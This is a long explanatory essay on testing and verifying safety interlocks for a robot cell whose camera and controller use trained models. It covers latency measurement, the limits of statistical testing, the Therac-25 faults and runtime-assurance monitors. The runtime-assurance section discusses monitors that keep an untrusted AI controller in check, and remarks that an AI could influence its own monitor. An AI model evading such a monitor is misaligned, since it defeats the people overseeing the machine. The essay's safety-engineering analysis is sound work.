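Maintenance staff sometimes keep a machine running with a faulty switch by bypassing its input, so that the logic ignores it. The 2005 DOE guide allows this only under strict control and with equivalent protection from procedures or other equipment. It also calls for testing the interlock with the bypass in place and again after its removal. At the cell, a technician bypasses door 1 while a colleague keeps people away from it. Opening door 1 should have no effect, but door 2, the button and the camera should still stop the arm. This test reveals swapped door cables, which an ordinary function test does not. After the technician removes the bypass, opening door 1 should stop the arm again.

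Reset tests check whether a stopped machine can start again by itself. For radiation interlocks, USPAS lists two rules against this. Restoring the circuit where it tripped, for instance by closing the door, must not be enough to resume radiation. The safety circuit must also not re-energise automatically, so someone has to reset it by hand at or near the main console. At the cell, the tester stops the arm by each cause in turn, including a power failure and a restart of the camera system, then clears the cause and waits to see whether the arm restarts. The tester should also try closing the door with the start button taped down. If the program checks only whether the button is down, the arm will start as soon as the door shuts.

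ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard on where to place protective devices, calls for extra measures against a restart wherever a whole person can fit inside the protected space. The builder must also consider whether someone inside could reach the restart control over, under, around or through the safeguard. A tester can try to reach it from inside with the arm isolated.

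Accelerator facilities add a search before each restart. Staff walk through the enclosure pressing confirmation buttons, placed so that the searchers see every area, and a warning follows before the beam starts. DOE's 2005 guide calls for repeating the search and the warning if anyone compromises the entry control. A tester can open a door halfway through a search and check that the buttons already pressed no longer count.

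### Response time and safe distance

An interlock can pass all these tests and still act too late, so a requirement needs a time limit. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance gives the example of a valve that closes within 5 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. For its vacuum valves, ESS allows 225 ms from detection to the end of the beam. For machinery, engineers turn the stopping time into a distance:

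$$S = K \times T + C$$

Here S is the safe distance between the place where the device detects a person and the danger zone. K is the person's approach speed, T is the total time from detection until the danger is over, and C is an allowance for how far part of the body can get past the device before it reacts.

The current standard, ISO 13855:2024, gives the formula as S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z. D<sub>DS</sub> is the former C, with more detailed rules, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page by the safety equipment maker Pilz, says Z covers factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes. K is 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 mm per second for hands and arms. The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall.

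It also excludes devices that only detect presence, such as the camera in the robot cell. Suppose the buyer removes door 2 and relies on the camera to stop the arm when someone walks in through the opening. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Typical | With the model's slowest response |
|---|---|---|
| Camera takes and sends a picture | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Trained model processes it | 80 ms | 300 ms |
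| Interlock's logic responds | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Power switches open | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Arm comes to rest | 350 ms | 350 ms |
| Total, T | 550 ms | 770 ms |
| K × T, before adding C | 880 mm | 1,232 mm |

If the installer uses the typical figure and the model then takes 300 ms, a person walking in can reach the danger zone 220 ms before the arm stops. Pilz adds that the 2024 edition counts any movement of the danger point after the device trips, so the testers should measure from the furthest point the arm can coast to.

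Huang and colleagues use a different rule, in which the time term covers only the camera and the computing, and a margin of 1.5 times the robot's braking distance replaces the mechanical stopping time. The extra half of a braking distance has to cover how far the person walks while the robot brakes. If the robot slows at a steady rate, this is enough only when the robot was moving at least four times as fast as the person, or 6.4 metres per second at the standard walking speed. Measuring the mechanical stopping time and including it in T is safer.

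### The slowest response of a trained model

For conventional machinery, Pilz's rule is that T is the highest of ten measurements. Ten are usually enough for a switch and a brake, whose timing varies little. A model's running time on a graphics processor varies with the chip's temperature and with whatever else the computer is doing. *FALCON* (2026) timed an image-recognition network over 100,000 pictures on several processors. On a small one of the kind used in vehicles and robots, the slowest picture took 4.4 times as long as the median. On a data-centre processor it took 23.6 times as long, with no other user's program on the chip. The paper concludes that such a delay "can be measured but not bounded". It promotes a rival type of chip, but its measurements still show why ten readings are too few.

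Suppose that one picture in 1,000 is slow. Ten measurements have a 1% chance of including a slow one. For a 95% chance, the testers need about 3,000 pictures, which takes two minutes at 25 pictures a second. If one in a million is slow, they need about 3 million pictures, or 33 hours, and in service a slow one would occur about every 11 hours. These figures assume that slow pictures occur at random, but in practice they are likely to cluster, for example when the processor overheats or a backup starts, so the test conditions matter as much as the number of pictures.

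Some acceptance limits use a percentile of response times instead of the maximum. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark, reports the time within which 99.9% of results arrive, partly to keep a run to about a day. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) proposes accepting a device if 99% of its results arrive within 100 ms while other programs compete for the chip. At ten results a second, this limit allows one late result every ten seconds on average. Percentiles are useful for comparing processors, but a safe distance also depends on how late the remaining results are.

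At the cell, the testers can measure the computing time and the mechanical stopping time that make up T separately. They log the time of every picture and every answer over at least a full shift. The AI controller, video recording and network traffic should all be running, with the cabinet closed and the room as warm as it gets. They then time at least ten stops at full speed and full reach with the heaviest workpiece. T is the sum of the longest computing time and the longest stopping time.

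*Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) points out that a model may not recognise an obstacle in the first picture that contains it. The wait for later pictures comes on top of the computing time, so the computing log does not include it. If the cell's model needs two more pictures, T grows by 80 ms and the distance by 128 mm. Timing some complete runs, from when a test dummy crosses the line to when the arm stops, captures this delay. These timings do not measure how often the model misses a person altogether.

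Since measurement cannot guarantee a maximum time for the model, the designer can add a watchdog, a timer in the conventional logic that removes the "no person present" signal if the model takes too long. With a limit of 150 ms for the model, T is at most 620 ms and the distance is at most 992 mm before C is added, however slow the processor becomes. However, every picture that takes longer than 150 ms stops the arm, even if nobody is there. The watchdog also gives the late-signal test a definite pass mark: the arm should keep running when the model takes 140 ms and stop when it takes 160 ms.

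### The signed record

A test record should let someone who was not there see what the testers did and repeat it. An entry for the frozen-picture test might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Stop the arm if the camera's picture is more than 150 ms old |
| Starting conditions | Cell empty, doors closed, arm packing, no forces or bypasses |
| Steps | Replay the last picture for 30 seconds |
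| Expected result | Signal disappears, switches A and B open, arm stops |
| Observed result | Signal stayed on; tester stopped the arm with the button |
| Versions | Logic program 1.4, camera software 2.2, model file 7 with its checksum, detection threshold 0.6 |
| Tester and date | Name, signature, date |
| Open defects | No. 12: software stamps pictures on arrival, so old ones look new |

The starting conditions matter because the same step can give different results from different starting states. The *Vault-1 Ionizing Radiation Interlock Testing Protocol* begins with the system fully disarmed and lists the colour that each lamp should show. The model needs its own version entry because a supplier can retrain it without changing the surrounding program. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows whether the model file is the one that passed the test.

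Injected faults also need careful records. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a toolkit that corrupts camera images and logs each fault's type and severity, the source image and the random seeds, so that a tester can recreate every corrupted image exactly.

At ESS, a defect that the testers cannot fix at once gets its own report. The retest goes into the same document as the failed test, so the failure stays on record. The engineers at the 2007 workshop wanted to keep completed validations, repair records and system descriptions but had not settled for how long (their slide reads "Keep for 75 Years?").

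### Who signs

USPAS recommends that the interlock engineer and someone active in running the facility sign to approve the test procedure, and that an authorised test leader and a line manager then sign the result. Smaller installations may use a simpler arrangement. *Test of Safety Interlocks for the Short Sample Test Facility*, a procedure for a magnet's power supply, has the responsible engineer or a section head name the people who may run the test, review the completed checklist and sign it. DOE suggested in 2014 that the person responsible for the access control system and the accelerator's operators sign to confirm that it works, and that the record stay in the control room for managers and auditors to examine.

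The tester should be someone other than the designer. A programmer who left door 2 out of the stop rule may well leave it out of the test too. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance refers to "preconceived mindsets" and calls for more independent reviewers as the required reliability rises. At level 1 a colleague on the development team may review the software, at level 2 the reviewer must come from outside the team, and at level 3 from an independent department. These rules are for software review, but the reasoning applies equally to site tests. An outsider misses things that the designer knows, such as an undocumented maintenance mode. The designer should therefore suggest tests and answer questions, while someone else works out the expected results from the requirements and runs the tests.

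Making the sign-off independent of the schedule is harder, because the line manager who signs often needs the machine running. Nordt and colleagues warn against declaring a system ready just to satisfy planners and managers. One safeguard is to have a named person decide, before first use, whether each open defect must be repaired or can be accepted, and to record each decision with the reason.

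## Why tests cannot cover everything the software may do

The signed record shows how the robot cell behaved in the cases the testers tried. They can try all 16 combinations of the four inputs to the interlock's fixed logic. The camera system's only input is a picture, but a 640 by 480 greyscale frame has 2 to the power of 2,457,600 possible versions. A year of continuous testing at 25 frames a second would cover about 788 million of them.

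Nearly all of those frames are visual noise that no camera would produce, so the total overstates the problem, but the number of plausible pictures is still very large. Suppose the testers distinguish 1,000 places on the floor, 20 postures, 50 kinds of clothing, 20 lighting conditions and 30 positions of the arm. One person in the cell can then appear in 600 million ways. Testing them all would take 278 days at 25 frames a second, without allowing any time for the person to change clothes. The testers also chose these categories themselves, and the model may respond differently to pictures in the same category.

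Engineers in other fields rarely test everything, but they can rely on continuity. A crane that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that engineers cannot rely on this with software, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and not from excessive stress that can be measured. Trained models have the same weakness. According to Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, simulation experiments show that an AI driver can get through a complex junction and still fail at a simpler one. A camera system that finds a crouching person in the darkest corner may also miss someone standing in good light, so testers cannot try only the hardest cases and assume the system will handle the easier ones.

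### A check that the program skipped

The 16 combinations are a complete test only if the logic has no memory apart from the start command. Each extra bit of memory can double the number of cases. An 8-bit counter has 256 values, which raises the number of cases from 16 to 4,096. Testing them all at two minutes each would take almost six days, and the tester may have no way to set the counter. Timing adds more cases when several tasks share data, because the result can depend on which task finishes first. Counter faults and timing faults both injured patients in the 1980s.

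The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-rays required a metal target in the beam's path, electrons required magnets to spread the beam, and a turntable moved the right equipment into place. A third turntable position, called "field light", put a mirror in the path so that staff could line up the patient. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which patients received massive overdoses. The older Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware.

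The software had to keep the beam off while the turntable was in the field-light position. While the operator set up a treatment, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a variable, and a separate routine checked the turntable only if that variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold values from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. On 17 January 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, the operator pressed the "set" button during one of those passes. The machine delivered a full-energy beam with no target in place and nothing to spread it. Leveson and Turner report that AECL fixed the fault by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value on each pass instead of adding one.

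To test the function of this check, a tester would leave the turntable in the field-light position, press "set" and confirm that the beam stays off. If the press falls on a random pass, the test has one chance in 256 of finding the fault. Repeating it 20 times raises the chance to about 7.5%, and a 95% chance takes 766 repetitions. The program started its critical tasks every tenth of a second, so if each pass took one such cycle, the fault was present for a tenth of a second in about every 26 seconds. Anyone who saw the beam come on would probably be unable to reproduce it, and might think they had made a mistake.

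Testing also missed a different fault at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, where the machine had treated more than 500 patients without a serious accident. In March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray, quickly corrected it to "e" for electron, and turned the beam on. The program did not apply the correction to some of its settings, and the patient received a massive overdose. Two AECL engineers spent a day running tests but could not reproduce the error message the operator had seen, and the machine went back into service. Three weeks later the same operator made the same quick correction with another patient. Both men died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription fast. Leveson and Turner note that he had to practise before he could type quickly enough to produce it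 reliably.

The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine, because they edited the settings in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the event "Computer selects wrong mode" without justification. The testing consisted of a small amount of work on a simulator and what the quality assurance manager first called 2,700 hours of tests. When users questioned him, he called it 2,700 hours "of use".

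### How many successes support a claim

Testers who cannot try every input can try a sample. Suppose an interlock fails on a fraction p of demands. The chance that it passes n independent demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers want that chance to be at most 5%, they need

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small p, this is close to 3/p. The table gives the number of failure-free demands at the upper limit of each safety integrity level.

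| Claim: p is below | Level | Failure-free demands | Time at two minutes each, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 29 | 1 hour |
| 0.01 | 2 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.001 | 3 | 2,995 | 4 days |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 29,956 | 6 weeks |

The usual term for this is 95% confidence, meaning that an interlock no better than the claimed limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This is different from a 95% chance that the interlock is better than the limit, which would also depend on what the testers knew beforehand. If the interlock fails even once during the run, the testers need more demands to support the same claim.

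The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, so 2,995 demands are enough whether the input comes from four switches or from a camera with 2 to the power of 2,457,600 possible frames. By the same formula, AECL would have needed about 750 million failure-free trials to support its figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends tests of this kind for software, most strongly at level 4, where they take longest. According to another part of the standard, such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

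The formula assumes, among other things, that the test demands resemble those of real use and occur in the same proportions, which is an easy assumption to break. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it for another. At the robot cell, 2,995 entries by the same two technicians in bright jackets would show little about entries by a cleaner in dark overalls. The 500 patients treated without incident at Tyler showed little about fast corrections, because few operators had become quick enough to make them.

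The demands must also be independent. If someone stands still in the cell for 12 seconds, the camera produces about 300 nearly identical pictures, which amount to little more than one trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives reasons why failures cluster in practice. For example, a sudden change in driving conditions can cause an autonomous vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. In the cell, low sun might blind the camera for an hour each afternoon in October, and a test campaign that finished in June would miss those failures.

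The software must stay the same during and after the tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and make the program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence. The same applies to changes in data. Shaw (2026) recalls in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. The company had validated its code months earlier and had changed only the data. A trained model is mostly a file of numbers, so replacing that file or adjusting the detection threshold also requires a new run without failures.

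Finally, the testers must be able to tell a failure from a success. They can test a door interlock by watching the arm, but when software answers questions in ordinary language, somebody has to interpret the answers. Sifakis argues that the results are then subjective unless the question is factual. A campaign of 29,956 demands also needs a program to judge the results, and a mistake in that program could hide failures.

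### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to meet far stricter requirements than any in the table. Littlewood and Strigini cite the rule for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even if a system meets this rule, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in that system. Showing with the same 95% confidence that a system meets the rule would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or 342,000 years on one machine.

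In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it takes to test software for rare failures with many machines running at once. Their example was a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Ten copies running in parallel would take 114,155 years to produce the first failure, on average, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They assumed that the chance of failure on each input stays constant, and noted that the problem is even harder if it varies.

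Littlewood and Strigini reached the same order of magnitude from the other direction, by calculating what an observer can expect after a perfect run. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the program, the probability that it will survive a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. Testers must first observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more.

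Testing software and repairing each fault as it appears is not a practical way to reach very high reliability. Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and estimated that it would need 23 repairs to reach the required reliability, with the last fault alone taking 340,000 years to find.

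However, Butler and Finelli found that testing can be short if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time in their example falls from over a million years to 16 days. They set this case aside because such systems are not usually real-time ones, but many interlocks wait months for a demand. If an interlock has one demand a year and fails on fewer than one in 1,000, its failures will be more than 1,000 years apart on average. Gathering the evidence for that takes 2,995 tests.

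The number of tests needed rises as demands on the interlock become more frequent. If someone opens a robot cell door once a day while the arm is moving, a target of one failure in 1,000 years requires a failure probability of about 1 in 365,000 per opening. To show this, testers would need 1.1 million failure-free openings, which would take four years at two minutes each. Engineers can get most of their confidence in a conventional interlock from its simple logic, but they have to rely on testing for the camera system, which makes 25 decisions a second.

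In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still thought the basic message was right. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated campaigns possible, but the doubt was now about the simulator and the program that judges the results. They also wrote that the limit on what can be claimed depends on the system and the money available for tests, and objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, and that of a newer reactor design needed 10⁻⁹. By the formula above, showing that a system meets the newer requirement would take three billion failure-free demands.

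### Adding what the engineers already know

These numbers leave out what the engineers already know, such as who wrote the program, how carefully others reviewed it and how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results. The assessor writes down a prior, which is a distribution of belief over the possible values of p, and each successful test shifts belief towards the smaller values.

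Choosing the prior is difficult because few people can honestly state a probability for every possible value of p. With conservative Bayesian methods, as Salako and Zhao explain, the assessor might state only a confidence θ that p is no greater than some ambitious engineering goal ε. The method then gives the most pessimistic result over all priors consistent with that statement.

With no failures, the worst prior is easy to find. To support the claim that p is at most b, where b is larger than ε, the good outcome should look as bad as possible, so all of θ goes at p = ε. The remaining belief goes just above b, where the claim is false but a run of successes is as likely as it can be. After n successes, the confidence that p is at most b is

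$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Suppose the goal is ε = 0.0001 and the claim is b = 0.001. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the interlock meets the goal, 830 successes raise confidence in the claim to 95%. If the assessor is only 50% confident beforehand, 3,270 successes are needed, more than the 2,995 given by the simple formula. The 95% here is a degree of belief about p, so it is not strictly comparable with the 95% in the simple formula. Prior evidence can therefore remove almost three quarters of the tests, but only if it is strong.

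The choice of prior can matter more than the test results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares two ways of supporting a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. An assessor who treats every probability of failure per demand as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands. If the assessor commits to only a few features of that prior and the method fills in the rest pessimistically, the number rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000. The paper adds that these partial beliefs strongly influence the answer when reliability requirements are ultra-high, so they need to be justified. It is still unclear how best to turn evidence into such beliefs.

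A good record with similar products is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n previous projects. For an observer who knows nothing else, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the probability is 92%, but this applies only if the new project resembles the old ones. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

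The assumption that demands are independent also remains a problem. Salako and Zhao included doubt about this assumption in their calculation and found that making it is sometimes harmless. They also found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, a long run of successes can eventually reduce it. One explanation is that an unreliable program whose failures come in clusters also produces long runs without failures. A proof could justify a high starting confidence in the cell's fixed logic. But the engineers cannot read the rule the trained model follows, so any high value for θ would have to come from earlier tests or similar models, and both raise the questions about realistic demands again.

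### Faults that come before the tests

All the figures so far measure failures to meet the requirements. If a requirement is wrong, a run of 29,956 demands without a failure shows that the interlock reliably follows that wrong requirement.

The British regulator HSE's booklet *Out of control* (2003) classified 34 incidents involving control systems by primary cause. FMLink's article for building managers, *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, gives the results.

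| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

In 59% of these incidents, the main cause lay in specification or design, so it was in place before anyone installed the equipment. The sample is small, with 15 incidents in the largest group. The analysis dates from the booklet's first edition in 1995, and its cases may not be typical, since the aim was to teach lessons from them. HSE maintains that the findings still apply.

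Path checks and function tests are good at finding wiring mistakes, which may be one reason installation and commissioning account for so few incidents. These tests cannot find a missing requirement, such as the cell's lack of a rule about thrown parts.

Shaw separates the steps at which this can go wrong. People have a need, somebody writes a requirement that stands in for it, somebody else turns that into a specification for the machine, and programmers write code to match. Most methods of checking software address only the last step. People may also not think to write down part of the need. Shaw describes a visit to a chemical company that had just moved its operators into a central control room with data from the whole plant. The company had less control than it expected, because experienced operators had been noticing trouble from a change of sound or a whiff of oil as they walked around.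 No specification listed those signals, so the control room could have passed a test against its specification.

A camera system can fail in situations that nobody thought to include in its examples. Suppose the requirement says "detect a person in the cell", and everyone who collects the training and test pictures imagines a standing adult. The model may then miss a technician lying under the conveyor, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal this, because the people who chose the test pictures left out the same case. Somebody has to watch how people use the cell, including during cleaning and repairs, and add the missing cases to the requirement before the testers choose their pictures.

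### Two arguments from 2026

Some recent papers make the stronger claim that checking AI is limited in principle, not by a lack of resources. Hasan (2026) argues this from mathematical logic in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random bits almost certainly have a complexity of about a million. Hasan encodes one episode of an AI system's behaviour (its input, its output and the safety rule) as a single string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output obeys the rule.

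The theorem applies to any fixed formal system that proves only true statements. When n is large enough, the system cannot prove for any particular x that both P(x) and K(x) > n are true. If it could, a short program could search the system's proofs until it found one of this form, then print that x. The program needs to contain only the rules of the formal system and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down, so for large n the program is far shorter than n bits. But the program prints x, so K(x) would be less than n, which contradicts the proof that K(x) > n.

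Hasan's proof does not establish its conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all rule-abiding behaviour of unbounded complexity. It shows that a formal system cannot prove both that an output x obeys the rule, P(x), and that x is highly complex. The system cannot prove the claim about complexity, as Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974, but certifying an output requires only P(x). If the rule is that a robot arm's commanded speed must not exceed 250 mm per second, a verifier needs to read only that speed, however complex the input picture is, and it can certify every compliant case. The same holds for any rule that a program can check case by case.

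The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether a given interlock works. The robot cell's logic is a single finite program with 16 input combinations, and trying them all shows whether it works. Hasan also describes the limit as applying to universal verification and recommends attaching a separate proof to each output. The obstacle to verifying the camera system is more basic, because the theorem assumes a formal rule that determines whether each output is correct, and nobody has a formula over pixels for "a person is in the cell".

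Sifakis argues that behavioural properties of AI "can only be refuted", because tests can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none. This is true of any program with too many inputs to try, but with ordinary software, engineers can also analyse the code, or at least measure how many of its lines and branches the tests exercised. Sifakis sees no equivalent measure for a neural network, so testers have no principled way to decide when they have tried enough kinds of situation.

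He puts the point too absolutely. Hasan cites research that proves properties of neural networks, for example that small changes to a given input will not change the output. Such proofs can show that a model is stable around one picture of an empty cell, but not that it recognises people. The zero-failure formula also supports a bounded claim, which falls between proof and refutation. Sifakis doubts this route for self-driving cars because manufacturers count simulated miles without showing that these correspond to real ones. A more representative sample of demands would at least partly answer this objection.

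Tests cannot show the buyer of a robot cell that its camera system never misses a person. The buyer can ask for a test of 2,995 separate entries without a miss, made by different people at different times of day and year, doing the jobs normally done there. That result would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the system misses fewer than one entry in 1,000. The claim holds only as long as the model, the camera and the work in the cell stay the same.

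## Separating the interlock from the AI and proving its logic

The AI controller that moves the robot cell's arm is harder to test than the camera system because it constantly chooses new movements, and nobody has written down which ones are right. The usual design leaves the AI unproven and puts a small, separate interlock between it and the hazard. The interlock must meet the safety requirements whatever the AI does, but it is simple enough for engineers to check completely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The AI may propose any action, but it keeps control of the machine only while the safety conditions hold.

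### Handing control to a backup

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that methods for verifying new kinds of controller arrive years or decades after the controllers do, and that a separate safety system lets engineers use new controllers sooner. In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine, a monitor watches the machine's state, and a simple backup controller takes over when the monitor detects danger.

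In the robot cell, the backup is just "cut the power". That would not work for a pendulum balancing upright, which falls over without power. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the full design around such a pendulum, with a small neural network to balance it. The backup is a textbook controller that corrects the motor in proportion to the pendulum's deviation from upright. The engineers first estimated the set of states from which this backup can always recover. They gave the set a simple shape, so that the monitor needs to calculate only one number:

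$$V = x^{T}Px$$

Here x lists the two measured angles and their speeds, and P is a fixed table of 16 numbers. V is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the recoverable set. The switching rule has two thresholds:

- If V reaches 1 while the network is in control, the backup takes over.
- The backup stays in control until V falls below 0.1, and then the network resumes.

With a single threshold, control could flicker between the network and the backup. The monitor also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the backup, which stabilised it.

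The monitor applies the rule every 2 milliseconds, so one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the next check. Applying the rule to the predicted next state would fix this. Nesti and colleagues left this out because computing time was short and their estimate of the set was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments. The slowest of 10,000 round trips to the network took 3.976 milliseconds, against a limit of 4. A longer run might well exceed that limit, but a late answer only switches control to the backup.

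The team's second machine was a wheeled rover driving down a corridor. Its monitor uses only a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances directly, so it needs no trained model. As the rover nears an obstacle, the monitor caps its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stops it until a person acknowledges the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle.

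### Caution and false stops

A simple monitor uses little information about the situation, so it must be designed for the worst case and may stop the machine too often. In the two-metre-wide corridor, generous safety zones at the rover's sides would have caused many false stops, so Nesti and colleagues made them smaller. They justified this partly by the network's own speed limit of 1 metre per second, which makes the interlock depend on the AI it is supposed to guard against. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands and the monitor still slowed the rover near the walls, but this was a single run on one course.

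*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes similar trouble with a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot's safety program stopped it so often in simulation that the researchers had to adjust the route planner. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem, in designs with a backup controller, to the estimate of the recoverable set. A more cautious estimate makes the backup take over sooner.

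Since 2014, F-16s have carried a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. Its designers still ranked its main purpose, "prevent collisions", last among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), premature and false interventions disrupt pilots and damage their trust in the system.

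One reply to the objection is to intervene later and more gently. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now. It calculates a safety margin:

$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T}h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big)\Big\}$$

φ_b(θ, x) is the predicted state θ seconds into the manoeuvre. The function h measures the distance from the limit, and h_b measures how far the aircraft ends up inside a region where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. Suppose the lowest permitted altitude is 1,000 metres and a pull-up started now would bottom out at 1,150 metres. The margin is 150 metres, so the pilot keeps full control. As the margin shrinks, the system blends in more of the backup's commands, and the backup takes over completely only at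 the limit.

The team tested this on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The system kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and area, even when pilots deliberately tried to break them. It supervised a human pilot, not an AI. Its guarantee also depends on a mathematical model of the aircraft.

Other designs choose between several backups, as Jäger and colleagues do, or let the learned and simple parts exchange information, as in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). Both add complexity to the part that engineers want to prove, and exchanging information could also let the AI influence its own monitor. This may be justified for an aircraft, which cannot be made safe by switching off its power. In the robot cell, recovering from a false stop takes a few seconds and a start command, so the simple interlock is the better choice.

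### Checking every state of the logic

Formal verification mathematically checks every state of a model, whereas testing covers a sample of cases. In model checking, a common method, engineers write a model of the logic and a property that must always hold. For the robot cell, the logic is either "running" or "stopped", and there are 32 possible inputs, made up of the 16 combinations with and without a start command. The checking program begins in the starting state, applies every input, notes which states it reaches, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no new ones.

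If the property is "whenever door 2 is open, both power switches are open", and the programmer left door 2 out of the stop rule, the checking program will return a sequence of steps that breaks it: close the doors, give the start command, open door 2. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, a paper on software for artificial organs, Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) regard these counterexamples as the method's real value, because engineers can see exactly how the system fails.

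For the cell's simple logic, model checking adds little to the half-hour test of all 16 combinations. It is more useful when the logic has memory, because a computer can quickly check the thousands of extra cases that a single counter adds. Model checking can also reveal an undocumented maintenance mode, but only if the engineers derive the model from the program itself.

A second method, theorem proving, proves the property by logical deduction instead of by visiting states. The developers of Paris Métro Line 14, which has driverless trains, proved the software's logic before they wrote the code. Malhotra and colleagues report that proof replaced unit testing entirely, and that the developers have found no faults since the line opened in October 1998. Unit tests check pieces of a program one at a time, so a complete train still needs testing even when proof replaces them. The fault record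 comes from the developers, and the head of a verification company co-wrote the paper that cites it.

The same paper reports that, before NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis of its control software found five timing faults that the developers thought testing would have missed. But faults of the same kind later suspended the probe's operations in flight.

### The Princess Marijke locks

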